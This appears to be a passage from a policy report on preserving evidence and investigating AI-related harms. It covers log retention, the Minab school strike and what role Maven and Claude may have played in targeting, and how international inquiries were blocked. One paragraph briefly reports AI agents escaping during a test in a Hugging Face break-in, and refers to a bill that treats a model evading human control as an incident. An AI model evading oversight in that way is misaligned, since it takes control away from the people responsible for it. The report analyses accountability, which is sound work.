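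Technical documentation lasts much longer. Article 18 requires providers to keep it for ten years after a system goes on the market, according to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor. An investigator who arrives after seven years might therefore find a detailed description of how the system was meant to work but no records of what it did.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They are part of the rules for high-risk systems, which will start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Even then, they would not generally cover conversations with ordinary chatbots, which are not usually high-risk systems.

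A court can impose a duty to preserve records much faster. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The order showed that a company can preserve conversations on this scale when it has to. But it was too broad in one way, since it affected hundreds of millions of people over one copyright case, and incomplete in another, since it exempted customers with zero-retention agreements.

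In the United States, the most direct proposal for preserving evidence is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require a developer to preserve weights and telemetry only after the Department of Homeland Security had determined that a serious incident had occurred and issued an order. The summary from the Office of Ted Lieu suggests a broader, general duty to preserve forensic records. The developer would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If a developer that keeps logs for 30 days took 20 days to notice an incident and another 15 to report it, it would already have deleted the logs from the time of the incident when it reported on day 35.

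The bill doesn't specify how long the developer must preserve the evidence. It also doesn't define "telemetry", so a developer could argue that the word covers technical measurements but not users' conversations. Once an order exists, the developer has a strong incentive to obey it, since breaches could cost up to $20 million a day.

Few misuse cases would lead to an order under the bill. A model evading human control counts even if nobody is hurt, but other unintended behaviour counts only if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge would not qualify, nor would a poisoning that put forty people in hospital. The bill also excludes what happens during structured testing, so OpenAI might be able to argue that the Hugging Face attack is excluded, because its agents were taking a test when they escaped. The drafters could hardly have allowed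 for that case, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

A simple amendment would fix the worst problem by starting the duty to preserve evidence when the developer first suspects an incident, rather than when an order arrives. The AI Incident Reporting Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would benefit from the same change. It would require a report within seven days but would not require developers to keep logs or weights in the meantime.

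### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A company that kept every conversation for years would hold unusually revealing records of its users, almost all of them innocent. Hackers could steal those records, and governments or hostile litigants could demand them. Removing names helps only partly, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The privacy objection to keeping records also has legal force in Europe, where the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act restate that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

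Privacy is a strong objection to keeping conversations, but it applies much less to most of the other evidence. Version histories, settings and the developer's own system prompts contain little or nothing about users. Weights can contain traces of personal data from training, but a developer could store old versions securely without learning anything new about anyone. Most of what an investigator needs to identify and rerun a model could therefore be kept for years with little loss of privacy.

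Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping conversations for a limited default period, which the company could extend to investigate an incident. They would also allow longer storage where the risks are higher, such as when an agent makes financial decisions or handles material about weapons. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on somebody recognising the risk before the conversation is deleted. If a water company employee asks how dosing controllers work, the question looks routine even if he plans to misuse the answer. Targeted retention will miss some of the most serious misuse, and the only way to keep a record of it is to keep innocent people's conversations as well.

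A provider could reduce the conflict by deleting the text of old conversations but keeping a hash of each one, with a secret value mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. If police later found a copy on a suspect's laptop, they could check whether it matched the original. The provider couldn't recover the text from the hash, so this would help only if a copy survived elsewhere.

Keeping all conversations for six months, in encrypted storage that outsiders could open only with a court order, seems worth the loss of privacy. An investigator who arrived ten days after an incident would have about 170 days of prior history instead of 20. Keeping conversations for several years would mostly help inquiries that start very late, while the archive and the potential damage from a leak would keep growing.

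Zero-retention agreements are harder to defend where a customer's work could be dangerous. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse under such agreements. They probably would, but a respectable laboratory can still employ someone who wants to hurt people. If that person used the laboratory's account, the provider would have no conversations to give the police.

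## The Minab school strike and the limits of investigating without access

The US military probably still has records that would show what AI contributed to the Minab strike, but it has released none of them. Journalists, human rights groups and a UN mission have established what hit the school and who died there without the military's help. The OPCW's investigators similarly worked mostly without Syria's help at Kafr Zeita. But almost everything the public knows about AI's role in the Minab strike comes from US officials, most of them anonymous.

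### The school, the missile and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which is part of Iran's armed forces. When the war began that morning, teachers started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One mother said the school rang at 11:08 and her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck. He and their daughter died. Airwars, which collected this testimony, also quotes a teacher who said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. Staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that room. An Iranian official spoke of three strikes, but most accounts describe two.

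Open-source investigators located the school within hours, but they also had to find out whether it was still part of the base. The wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR. On 12 March, Reuters reported that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing. Satellite images showed its coloured walls and playground markings. This evidence also bears on negligence, because it shows that the US military could have learned from public sources that the building was a school, regardless of what its own database recorded.

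President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran", without providing evidence, according to ProPublica. The next day Bellingcat published its analysis of a video from Mehr, an Iranian news agency. The video showed a Tomahawk hitting the base while smoke was already rising near the school. It proves that the United States struck the area but doesn't show a missile hitting the school. Munitions experts also identified Tomahawk fragments in photographs taken at the site, though outsiders have to rely on Iranian sources for where the fragments landed. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. Together these points make a strong case that the United States hit the school, and in May a senior US commander came close to conceding it.

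The death toll took longer to settle. In March, outlets such as Middle East Eye reported at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 168. On 9 April the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official figure from 168 to 156. Rescuers could not identify about 40 per cent of the bodies at first, and many families had to rely on DNA tests, which probably explains the errors in the early counts. The correction makes the new figure more credible, since the Iranian government had no propaganda reason to reduce it.

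The prosecutor's 156 consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. It leaves out the unborn child, and it leaves out the driver because it doesn't have his name. Without those two, the prosecutor's total is 154. Both counts then include 34 adults, so they differ by three children. Airwars' published list contains two pairs of boys' names so similar that each pair may be one boy under two spellings. The true toll is very probably within a few of 156.

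### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's crackdown on protesters. The mission had begun investigating the school strike by March, as Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* reported. In its report, A/HRC/63/61, dated 14 September 2026, the mission also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, which makes the report hard to dismiss as Iranian propaganda.

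*UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, gives the fullest account of the mission's evidence. The mission interviewed 73 people for its whole report, only part of which is about Minab, and studied satellite images, videos, photographs, weapon remains and official Iranian statements. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

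The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door caused the damage. Two direct hits on the centre of one building are hard to explain as an aiming error. But the damage can't show whether the people who chose the building knew it was a school. The mission's finding is consistent with reports that US officers thought they were attacking part of the base.

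The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. An attack can be indiscriminate even if the missiles hit exactly what their operators aimed at because, as Human Rights Watch explains, the term includes any attack not directed at a specific military objective. In March, the organisation noted that nobody had put forward evidence of such an objective in or near the school grounds. YAC News's headline omits the standard of proof and presents the crime as established. CNN's headline, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), is closer to the mission's finding.

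News reports differ slightly on how many deaths the mission counted. YAC News gives at least 156. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives at least 178 for two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, leaving 156 for Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives 157, but Shalev gives the same number of children as Airwars and probably took both figures from there.

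According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. After the report came out, a White House spokesperson said that Iran was the only party to the war that had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, since the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. In the remarks AP quotes, neither disputed the location, the missile or the number of dead. The lack of a reply hindered the mission more on other questions, because investigators couldn't read the military's file on the target or question the officers who approved the strike.

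### The inquiry the Pentagon has not published

The US military's own investigators suspected within a week that American forces were responsible, according to two officials cited by Reuters on 5 March. Their preliminary findings, described by The New York Times on 11 March, were that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the base, and the data had apparently never been updated.

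A formal investigation followed. A US official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The investigators therefore have access to witnesses and records that outsiders lack. On 27 March the UN's human rights chief urged Washington to finish the inquiry (Arab News, *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike*, 2026).

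Officials have said much less on the record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee on 30 April that the matter "remains under investigation". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the same committee that his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 incidents described in a newspaper article. He said that only Minab "correlated with a US strike". When asked, he would not say that the United States was responsible. He added that "an outside organization" was leading the formal investigation and that it was nearly over.

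Cooper also described the girls' school as "an active IRGC base", which contradicts the satellite images and the school's own website. If the investigation has found evidence that the IRGC was using the building, the Pentagon has an obvious reason to publish it.

Pressure on the Pentagon to publish its findings grew over the summer. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by 95.5 WSB, set out on 1 July how much was still unknown. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a demand from Congress on 13 July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report from the same month that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

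None of this produced an official account. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still had to rely on public evidence to assess the strike's legality. By early December, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The US government has explained a similar mistake before. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Eleven weeks later the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told Congress in a public hearing how it had happened. Intelligence officers had used a poor method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. One officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the explanation, but outsiders could examine it.

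### What officials have said about AI

The New York Times reported on 11 March that the military was still investigating whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the strike, according to Futurism. Officials were already calling it "human error" regardless of the answer. The Washington Post, which spoke to more than a dozen anonymous people in the United States and Israel, also reported a probable intelligence error, according to the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Also on 11 March, Cooper publicly confirmed that US forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data, as Amnesty International notes, though he was talking about the war as a whole.

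In another March report, Albergotti wrote that the initial speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". Even if his sources were right to blame human analysts, software could still have contributed, and the military had not finished checking. By then, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to Hegseth to ask how much the strikes in Iran relied on AI.

Later reports explained how the data had stayed out of date. Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and wrote a note. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, officers missed the note, and the military's systems did not communicate with one another. The note apparently never reached the targeting database.

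According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN then reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and has an incentive to make American commanders look reckless. Its summary refers to targets in Iran generally, so it doesn't establish that anyone bypassed a warning about the school.

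The missed note and the bypassed warnings suggest that different people were at fault. If the planners could not search the system that held the note, the fault lay largely with whoever had left the systems unconnected, but the commander was at fault if he or she overrode an on-screen warning. Both reports could be true, since a database might warn that an entry is old without recording what has changed.

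In September, according to Erfan, officials involved in the unreleased investigation told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Their account and Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school site are the best public evidence that AI played a part, because the sources had apparently seen the investigators' material. But "overreliance" describes how people used the software and doesn't mean that the software misread its data. Similarly, Chennamkulath (2026) puts AI in the headline of *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* but identifies the outdated record as the basic problem.

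Any of these anonymous sources might have had a motive to shift blame. An officer under investigation might prefer to blame software, and an official who had promoted Maven might prefer to blame the officer. The Pentagon had also just fallen out with Anthropic, so some officials may have been happy to see Claude blamed. The sources' accounts are most believable where people with different interests agree, as they do about the outdated data.

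### What Maven and Claude did in the war

Reports differ on Claude's role inside Maven. According to Futurism's summary of The New York Times, Claude helped "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Identifying a point of interest may only tell an analyst where to look, whereas ranking a target affects what the military attacks and when.

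None of these accounts reports that Claude suggested the school. Even Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site doesn't show that Claude was involved, because Maven has many other functions. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that by September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A recommendation from Maven might be a language model's judgement, the output of an image-recognition program, or an old database entry that the software had sorted to the top of a list. Knowing only whether "AI" chose the school may therefore explain very little.

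### Fewer people to check

Summarising Bloomberg, Erfan also mentions a "gutted civilian-protection office". After 2022 the Pentagon built up a programme to reduce civilian harm, including a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In 2025, under Hegseth, it moved to dismantle much of this work. Civilian-protection specialists can help commanders recognise schools and hospitals near a target, so they might have caught the error, but nobody has publicly shown that one would have reviewed this target.

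The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, the month of the strike, according to an audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This is evidence of weak oversight in general, but the office would probably not have checked individual targets even at full strength.

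### Whether the strike would have happened without Maven

Outdated data, human error and overreliance on AI can all have contributed to the same strike. Most of the published accounts are therefore easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. What they leave open is whether the missiles would have hit the school if nobody had used Maven. There are at least four possibilities:

- **Maven passed on an old target.** Planners may already have meant to destroy every building listed as part of the base, in which case they would have hit the school anyway. Reuters found that the attack hit at least six other buildings in the compound, which fits this explanation.
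- **Maven moved the target up the list.** The entry may have been one of thousands that nobody planned to attack soon, until the software ranked it highly. In that case Maven was probably a cause, because a later strike would have allowed more time for someone to correct the record.
- **Maven left less time for checking.** The software may have produced targets faster than people could review them. It would then be a cause only if a longer review would have found the school.
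- **Maven missed the signs of a school.** It may have had recent images with playground markings and failed to flag them. The investigator would then have to decide what a properly working system should have noticed.

The first possibility doesn't require AI, as the bombing of the Belgrade embassy shows. The third seems the most natural reading of "overreliance", but it is hard to prove, because a reviewer with an extra hour might have searched for the school online or might have looked up the same outdated entry and approved the target.

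The staff cuts complicate the comparison further. If Maven was doing work that people used to do, an investigator has to decide what would have replaced it. A full team of analysts might well have caught the error. If the military had had the same reduced staff and no software, it might have attacked fewer targets that day, or just as many with even less checking. Whether the strike would have happened without AI depends on which alternative is assumed, and the Pentagon's investigators would have to say which one they were using.

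On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that people and software relied on an old record that someone should have corrected years earlier. Maven may have made the mistake more likely or made it happen sooner, but nobody outside the US government can say how much difference it made.

Lawfare, a US law and policy site, argues that AI's causal role matters less than people think, because the problem is how the Defense Department used the technology. This is a good argument about responsibility, since the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the attacker can't hand that duty to a program. Amnesty International wrote that relying on outdated intelligence about the school would be a serious violation of the duty to take precautions. But anyone who wants to prevent another such strike still needs to know what part AI played. Better record-keeping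 would fix a stale database, but it might not help if software was producing targets faster than officers could check them.

### The answers so far

The table applies the six questions from the start of the report to Minab. "Firm" means that several independent kinds of evidence agree.

| Question | Who has answered it | Evidence | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur as alleged? | Open-source investigators, the UN mission and Minab's prosecutor | Videos, satellite images, missile fragments, witnesses and names of the dead | Firm, apart from small differences in the toll |
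| Did anyone use an AI system in the events that led to it? | Cooper for the war as a whole; Bloomberg's sources for the school | A public statement; anonymous accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry | Firm for the war, moderate for the school |
| Which system, and which version? | News organisations | Officials name Maven, with Claude inside it | Moderate for Maven, weak for Claude; no version known |
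| Who operated it, and under what instructions? | The New York Times, in part | Anonymous officials say Central Command officers created the coordinates | Moderate for the command; no individuals or instructions known |
| What did its output contribute? | Nobody outside the Pentagon | Conflicting or incomplete accounts from officials | Unanswered |
| Was it misuse, negligence, malfunction or human error? | Officials say human error; the UN mission found that the building was the intended target | Leaks from the inquiry; the pattern of damage | A stray missile is very unlikely; negligence is plausible but unproven |

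Outsiders' answers are weaker when the evidence is on the military's computers than when it is at the school. Tomahawk fragments point to the United States, but a recommendation on a screen leaves no evidence at the scene. To learn what happened on those computers, outsiders have depended on officials willing to leak, which gives them partial access that the public can't check.

Calling the strike a "mistake", as several US politicians have done, doesn't answer the last question either. Another Lawfare article points out that mistakes in selecting a target do not excuse the military from responsibility. An honest mistake can still be negligent if the people who made it ignored warnings or skipped an easy check.

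### The records that would show what AI contributed

A fairly small set of records could answer most of the remaining questions:

- **The building's entry in the targeting database, with its edit history.** This would show what the military thought the building was, when anyone last checked and whether the analyst's note was ever attached.
- **Target lists from before planners used Maven.** These would show whether the school was already due to be attacked.
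- **Maven's log for this target.** It should show when the software proposed the site, which data and functions it used, how highly it ranked the target and which version was running.
- **Any instructions given to Claude about the site, and its answers.** If there were none, that would clear Claude of a direct part in choosing the school, provided the logs were complete.
- **Warnings and approvals.** Investigators would need to know what officers saw, who overrode any warning, how long the review took and whether anyone checked the site against the list of places the military must not strike.
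- **The missiles' programmed aim points.** These would test the UN mission's finding that the school was the intended point of impact.

The officers' testimony would help explain these records but couldn't replace them, because people who approved a target that turned out to be a school may sincerely remember checking it more carefully than they did.

The target lists and Maven's log are the most important evidence for whether AI helped cause the strike. If the school's building appeared on the first day's list only after Maven ranked it, the case that the software contributed to the strike would be much stronger.

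Investigators could then test the explanation by restoring the database as it stood on 27 February and running the same version of Maven many times, with and without the analyst's note. If the school dropped off the list whenever the note was included, the missing note would be the main technical fault. If Maven kept recommending the school even with the note included, better record-keeping alone would not have prevented the strike.

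## How investigations are blocked and what survives

The Pentagon's investigators can question the officers behind the Minab strike and read the targeting records, but the Pentagon decides whether anyone else learns what they found. Besides keeping a report secret, a powerful party can block an investigation by refusing to authorise it, ending its mandate, keeping investigators out of the country, cutting their funding or staff, or persuading people not to believe them. Preventing an inquiry from starting can do more damage than cutting its funding later, because investigators who lose their funding may still have the evidence they collected.

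### An accusation that nobody could test

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which may then order an investigation. A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American help. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did ordinary public health work, and the UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council that she knew of no such weapons programme. Russia called a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members in Geneva, which ended in September without agreement. In October, Russia lodged the first complaint any country had made under Article VI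 of the Convention, and proposed that a commission of all 15 Security Council members investigate. The proposal failed on 2 November. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the ten other members abstained.

Russia got two of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to stop the proposal. That was a reasonable result given how weak the evidence was. But the United States, one of the two accused countries, could have vetoed the inquiry however strong the evidence had been. If the proposal had passed, the accuser and one of the accused would both have sat on the commission. A procedure like this can't establish whether an accusation is true. It also left Ukraine with no independent finding to cite when Russia repeats the claim.

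The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism doesn't need the Security Council's approval, but it covers only the alleged use of a weapon, and Russia's complaint was mainly about development. If AI investigations needed the Council's approval, the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, could each veto an inquiry into their own companies or armed forces.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017

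The Council can agree on an investigation when no permanent member expects to lose by it, or when refusing would look worse. On 7 August 2015 all 15 members voted to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), obliged Syria to give the JIM access to any place, person or material that the JIM had reasonable grounds to consider relevant. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the JIM would help establish who had used the weapons.

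The resolution also limited the JIM to one year, with the possibility of extension. This turned out to be its most important provision, because Russia couldn't veto a resolution the Council had already passed, but it could veto the new resolution that each extension needed.

In August and October 2016 the JIM reported that Syrian government forces had carried out three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015, and that Islamic State had used mustard gas at Marea. At the end of October the Council extended the JIM by just under three weeks, according to UN News' *Security Council extends mandate of UN-OPCW body on chemical weapons use* (2016), and it agreed to a full year only in November. No country had cast a veto, but the uncertainty halted the investigation. Uruguay's ambassador later said that six months had passed before the JIM was working again, and that many experienced staff had left.

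On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed around 100 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) was due to report on the attack on 26 October. On 24 October the United States asked the Security Council to vote on extending the JIM's mandate for another year. Russia proposed postponing the vote until 7 November so that members could read the report first. It lost the vote on postponement and then vetoed the extension, which had 11 votes in favour. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records the Russian ambassador's complaint that the Americans were putting the cart before the horse.

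If the Council reads a report before deciding whether to renew the investigators' contract, their jobs depend on whom they blame, even though that order sounds fair. Egypt, which had voted for the extension in October, later argued that the Council should consider the report and the extension separately.

The JIM's head, Edmond Mulet, presented its report on 7 November. The JIM held the Syrian government responsible for Khan Shaykhun and Islamic State responsible for a mustard gas attack at Umm Hawsh. It had examined eight explanations for Khan Shaykhun, including that someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government. Its best evidence was laboratory work indicating that the sarin had very probably been made from an ingredient in Syria's original stockpile. The JIM could not establish which type of aircraft had dropped the bomb, or whether the aircraft had taken off from the Shayrat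 air base.

Russia and Syria then attacked the investigators' credibility. According to the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*, Russia's representative objected that the JIM had worked remotely, had not kept a proper chain of custody and had relied on groups such as the White Helmets, a rescue service in opposition areas. He also called words like "most likely" unacceptable, and Syria's ambassador had counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely".

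Some of these criticisms were fair. The JIM never went to Khan Shaykhun, because it was too dangerous, and it took no samples when it visited Shayrat. Mulet explained that the base covered about ten square kilometres and that nobody could say where to look. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, which both wanted the JIM to continue, also doubted parts of the report. The complaint about the word "likely" is much weaker, because an investigator working in a war zone will be unsure of some things, and a report that didn't say so would deserve less trust. The undeclared bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 have since strengthened the JIM's conclusion.

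On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017) also describes a rival Russian text, put forward by Bolivia, under which the Council would have extended the JIM for a year and asked it to send teams to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat. It got four votes. Russia can say it offered to extend the JIM, and the visits might have been useful. But the text also included praise for Syria's "full and profound cooperation", and its critics thought it would cast doubt on the JIM's earlier findings.

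The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to leave time for a compromise. CGTN's *UN fails to adopt resolution on Syrian chemical weapons inquiry* reports that twelve members voted for it, Bolivia voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The mandate ran out that day. This veto is the hardest to explain as an attempt to improve the JIM, since another month would have done Russia little harm if it wanted a reformed investigation.

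The JIM's published reports survived, and so did the Fact-Finding Mission, which belonged to the OPCW and didn't need the Council's permission. But for about 19 months, no international body was investigating who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and the attack on Douma happened during that time.

### Going round the veto at the OPCW

No member of the OPCW has a veto. In May 2018, 11 members, including the United Kingdom, France and the United States, asked for a special conference. Britain had its own motive, because it blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury that March. Britain's draft became the mandate of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT).

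Opponents proposed five amendments, none of which got more than 23 votes. On 27 June the conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 26 abstentions. The treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and the draft got 77 per cent. However, the 82 countries in favour were well under half of the OPCW's 193 members. Russia, China, Iran and Syria voted against, as did countries that weren't Assad's allies, including India, South Africa and the Philippines.

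Russia objected that the conference had no right to do this. Kalamanov (2018), who led the Russian delegation, argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to say who had violated the Convention, and that members could create one only by amending the treaty under Article XV. He also argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was an important element of that power.

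His second argument is weak, because naming a government doesn't coerce it, and the IIT can't impose a penalty. His first argument is more serious, because the Convention doesn't plainly give the OPCW the job of naming attackers. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, relies on the conference's general power to oversee the treaty and review compliance. It also cites a paragraph in the treaty's verification annex that requires inspectors to report any information they come across that might identify a weapon's origin. The decision borrows this language to direct staff to identify the perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. Using that reporting duty to justify a permanent team that looks for culprits is a stretch, but defensible.

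Russia's alternative was also less neutral than it sounds, because it would have let Syria veto a team set up to investigate Syria. Under Article XV, a single member's vote against an amendment defeats it.

After losing the vote, opponents tried to stop the work through procedure and money. In November 2018, Russia and China proposed that a working group review the decision before any investigation began, but lost by 82 votes to 30, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*. Russia and Iran then forced a vote on the OPCW's budget, which would partly pay for the new powers. Members, who had never voted on a budget before, passed it by 99 to 27, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*.

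The investigation survived, but with less cooperation than before. Syria had given the JIM information and let its technical teams visit Damascus and Shayrat in the autumn of 2017, but it gave the IIT no such help. al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* describes how the team repeatedly asked the government for its side of the story before publishing its first report in 2020, and got no answer. The IIT chose not to treat this silence as evidence of guilt, which was fair to Syria but also meant that Syria lost nothing by staying silent. Syria might well have stopped cooperating with any investigator after Khan Shaykhun, but a government can more easily refuse entry when a large ally says the investigators have no legal right to exist.

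### Saving evidence before there is a court

By the time Russia closed the JIM, the UN General Assembly had already bypassed the Security Council in another way. In 2014 Russia and China had vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. No other international court could try the crimes, and evidence was being lost every month. Liechtenstein, working closely with Qatar, proposed a body without judges or prosecutors that would collect and preserve evidence and prepare case files for any court that might eventually be able to use them.

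On 21 December 2016 the Assembly created this body, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). Human Rights Watch (2016) reports that the vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, and that Syria, Russia, China and Iran voted against. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the debate, Syria's ambassador said that the UN Charter forbids interference in a country's domestic affairs and bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. Russia's representative argued that the Assembly can't give a new body powers that the Assembly itself lacks, and that it had only set up commissions of inquiry with the consent of the country concerned. He predicted that courts would not accept the IIIM's material as evidence.

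The Assembly had a reasonable answer to most of these objections. The Assembly has no power to prosecute, but neither does the IIIM, which can't arrest suspects or force witnesses to talk. The International Court of Justice had also accepted in 2004 that the Assembly and the Security Council often deal with the same conflict in parallel. The objection about consent was stronger politically than legally, since a government accused of mass killing was unlikely to consent.

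Russia's practical prediction now looks wrong. The IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* reports that authorities in 17 jurisdictions had sent it 544 requests for help by 31 January 2026. France has issued arrest warrants for Assad and former senior officials over chemical attacks, according to the IIIM's December 2025 bulletin (IIIM, 2025). A request for help doesn't prove that a judge admitted the material at trial, but prosecutors would not keep asking for files that were useless to them.

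The IIIM at first relied on voluntary donations, and Syria's ambassador argued that the governments paying for it would choose the results. In 2020 it moved to the UN's regular budget, which mostly answers that complaint, but IIIM (2025) reported that this funding had not changed since, although the IIIM's workload had grown. Governments can weaken an investigator this way without voting against it. The IIIM also got permission to investigate inside Syria only after the government changed.

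In AI cases, it is useful to separate saving evidence from judging it. States that can't agree on who should investigate an AI-assisted attack might still agree that somebody should keep a copy of the logs. But they would have to agree within weeks, before the developer deleted the logs as part of its routine.

### Dismissing the investigators

A government can close its own inquiries more easily than an international one. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private security experts, studied major hacks. Its 2024 report found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, which showed that the board was willing to criticise a powerful company.

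The board then began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. The group had broken into several of America's largest phone companies and obtained call records and some communications of senior political figures. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board had not yet reported on Salt Typhoon.

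The department said it was ending the misuse of resources. The order covered every advisory committee, so it isn't good evidence that anyone wanted to stop this particular inquiry, though it had that effect. An executive order had led to the board's creation, no law protected its members, and one letter was enough to remove them. The Biden administration had asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited power to demand evidence, but Congress had not done so.

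The technical investigation went on without the board. In August 2025, US agencies and their counterparts in a dozen other countries published a joint warning that described the hackers' methods and linked them to three Chinese companies. Attribution survived quite well because intelligence agencies and the FBI had their own reasons to pursue it. Losing the board did more harm to the inquiry into why the phone companies had been so easy to break into and whether regulators should have noticed. An AI board set up in the same way could lose its members just as quickly. Establishing it by law would help, but Congress can be blocked too. In September 2026, one senator's objection stalled the bill for an AI Safety Board.

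### Keeping a finished report secret

In September 2020, the UN Panel of Experts that later wrote about the Kargu-2 drone in Libya finished an interim report accusing several countries, including Russia, of breaking the arms embargo. Germany wanted the Security Council's sanctions committee to publish it, but the committee works by consensus, and Russia and China blocked publication.

This achieved little. Diplomats from all 15 Council members had access to the report, and journalists soon described its contents. The Panel also kept working, and its final report appeared the following March. Withholding a report is much more effective when only one institution has it, as with the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab. Only fragments of that inquiry have leaked.

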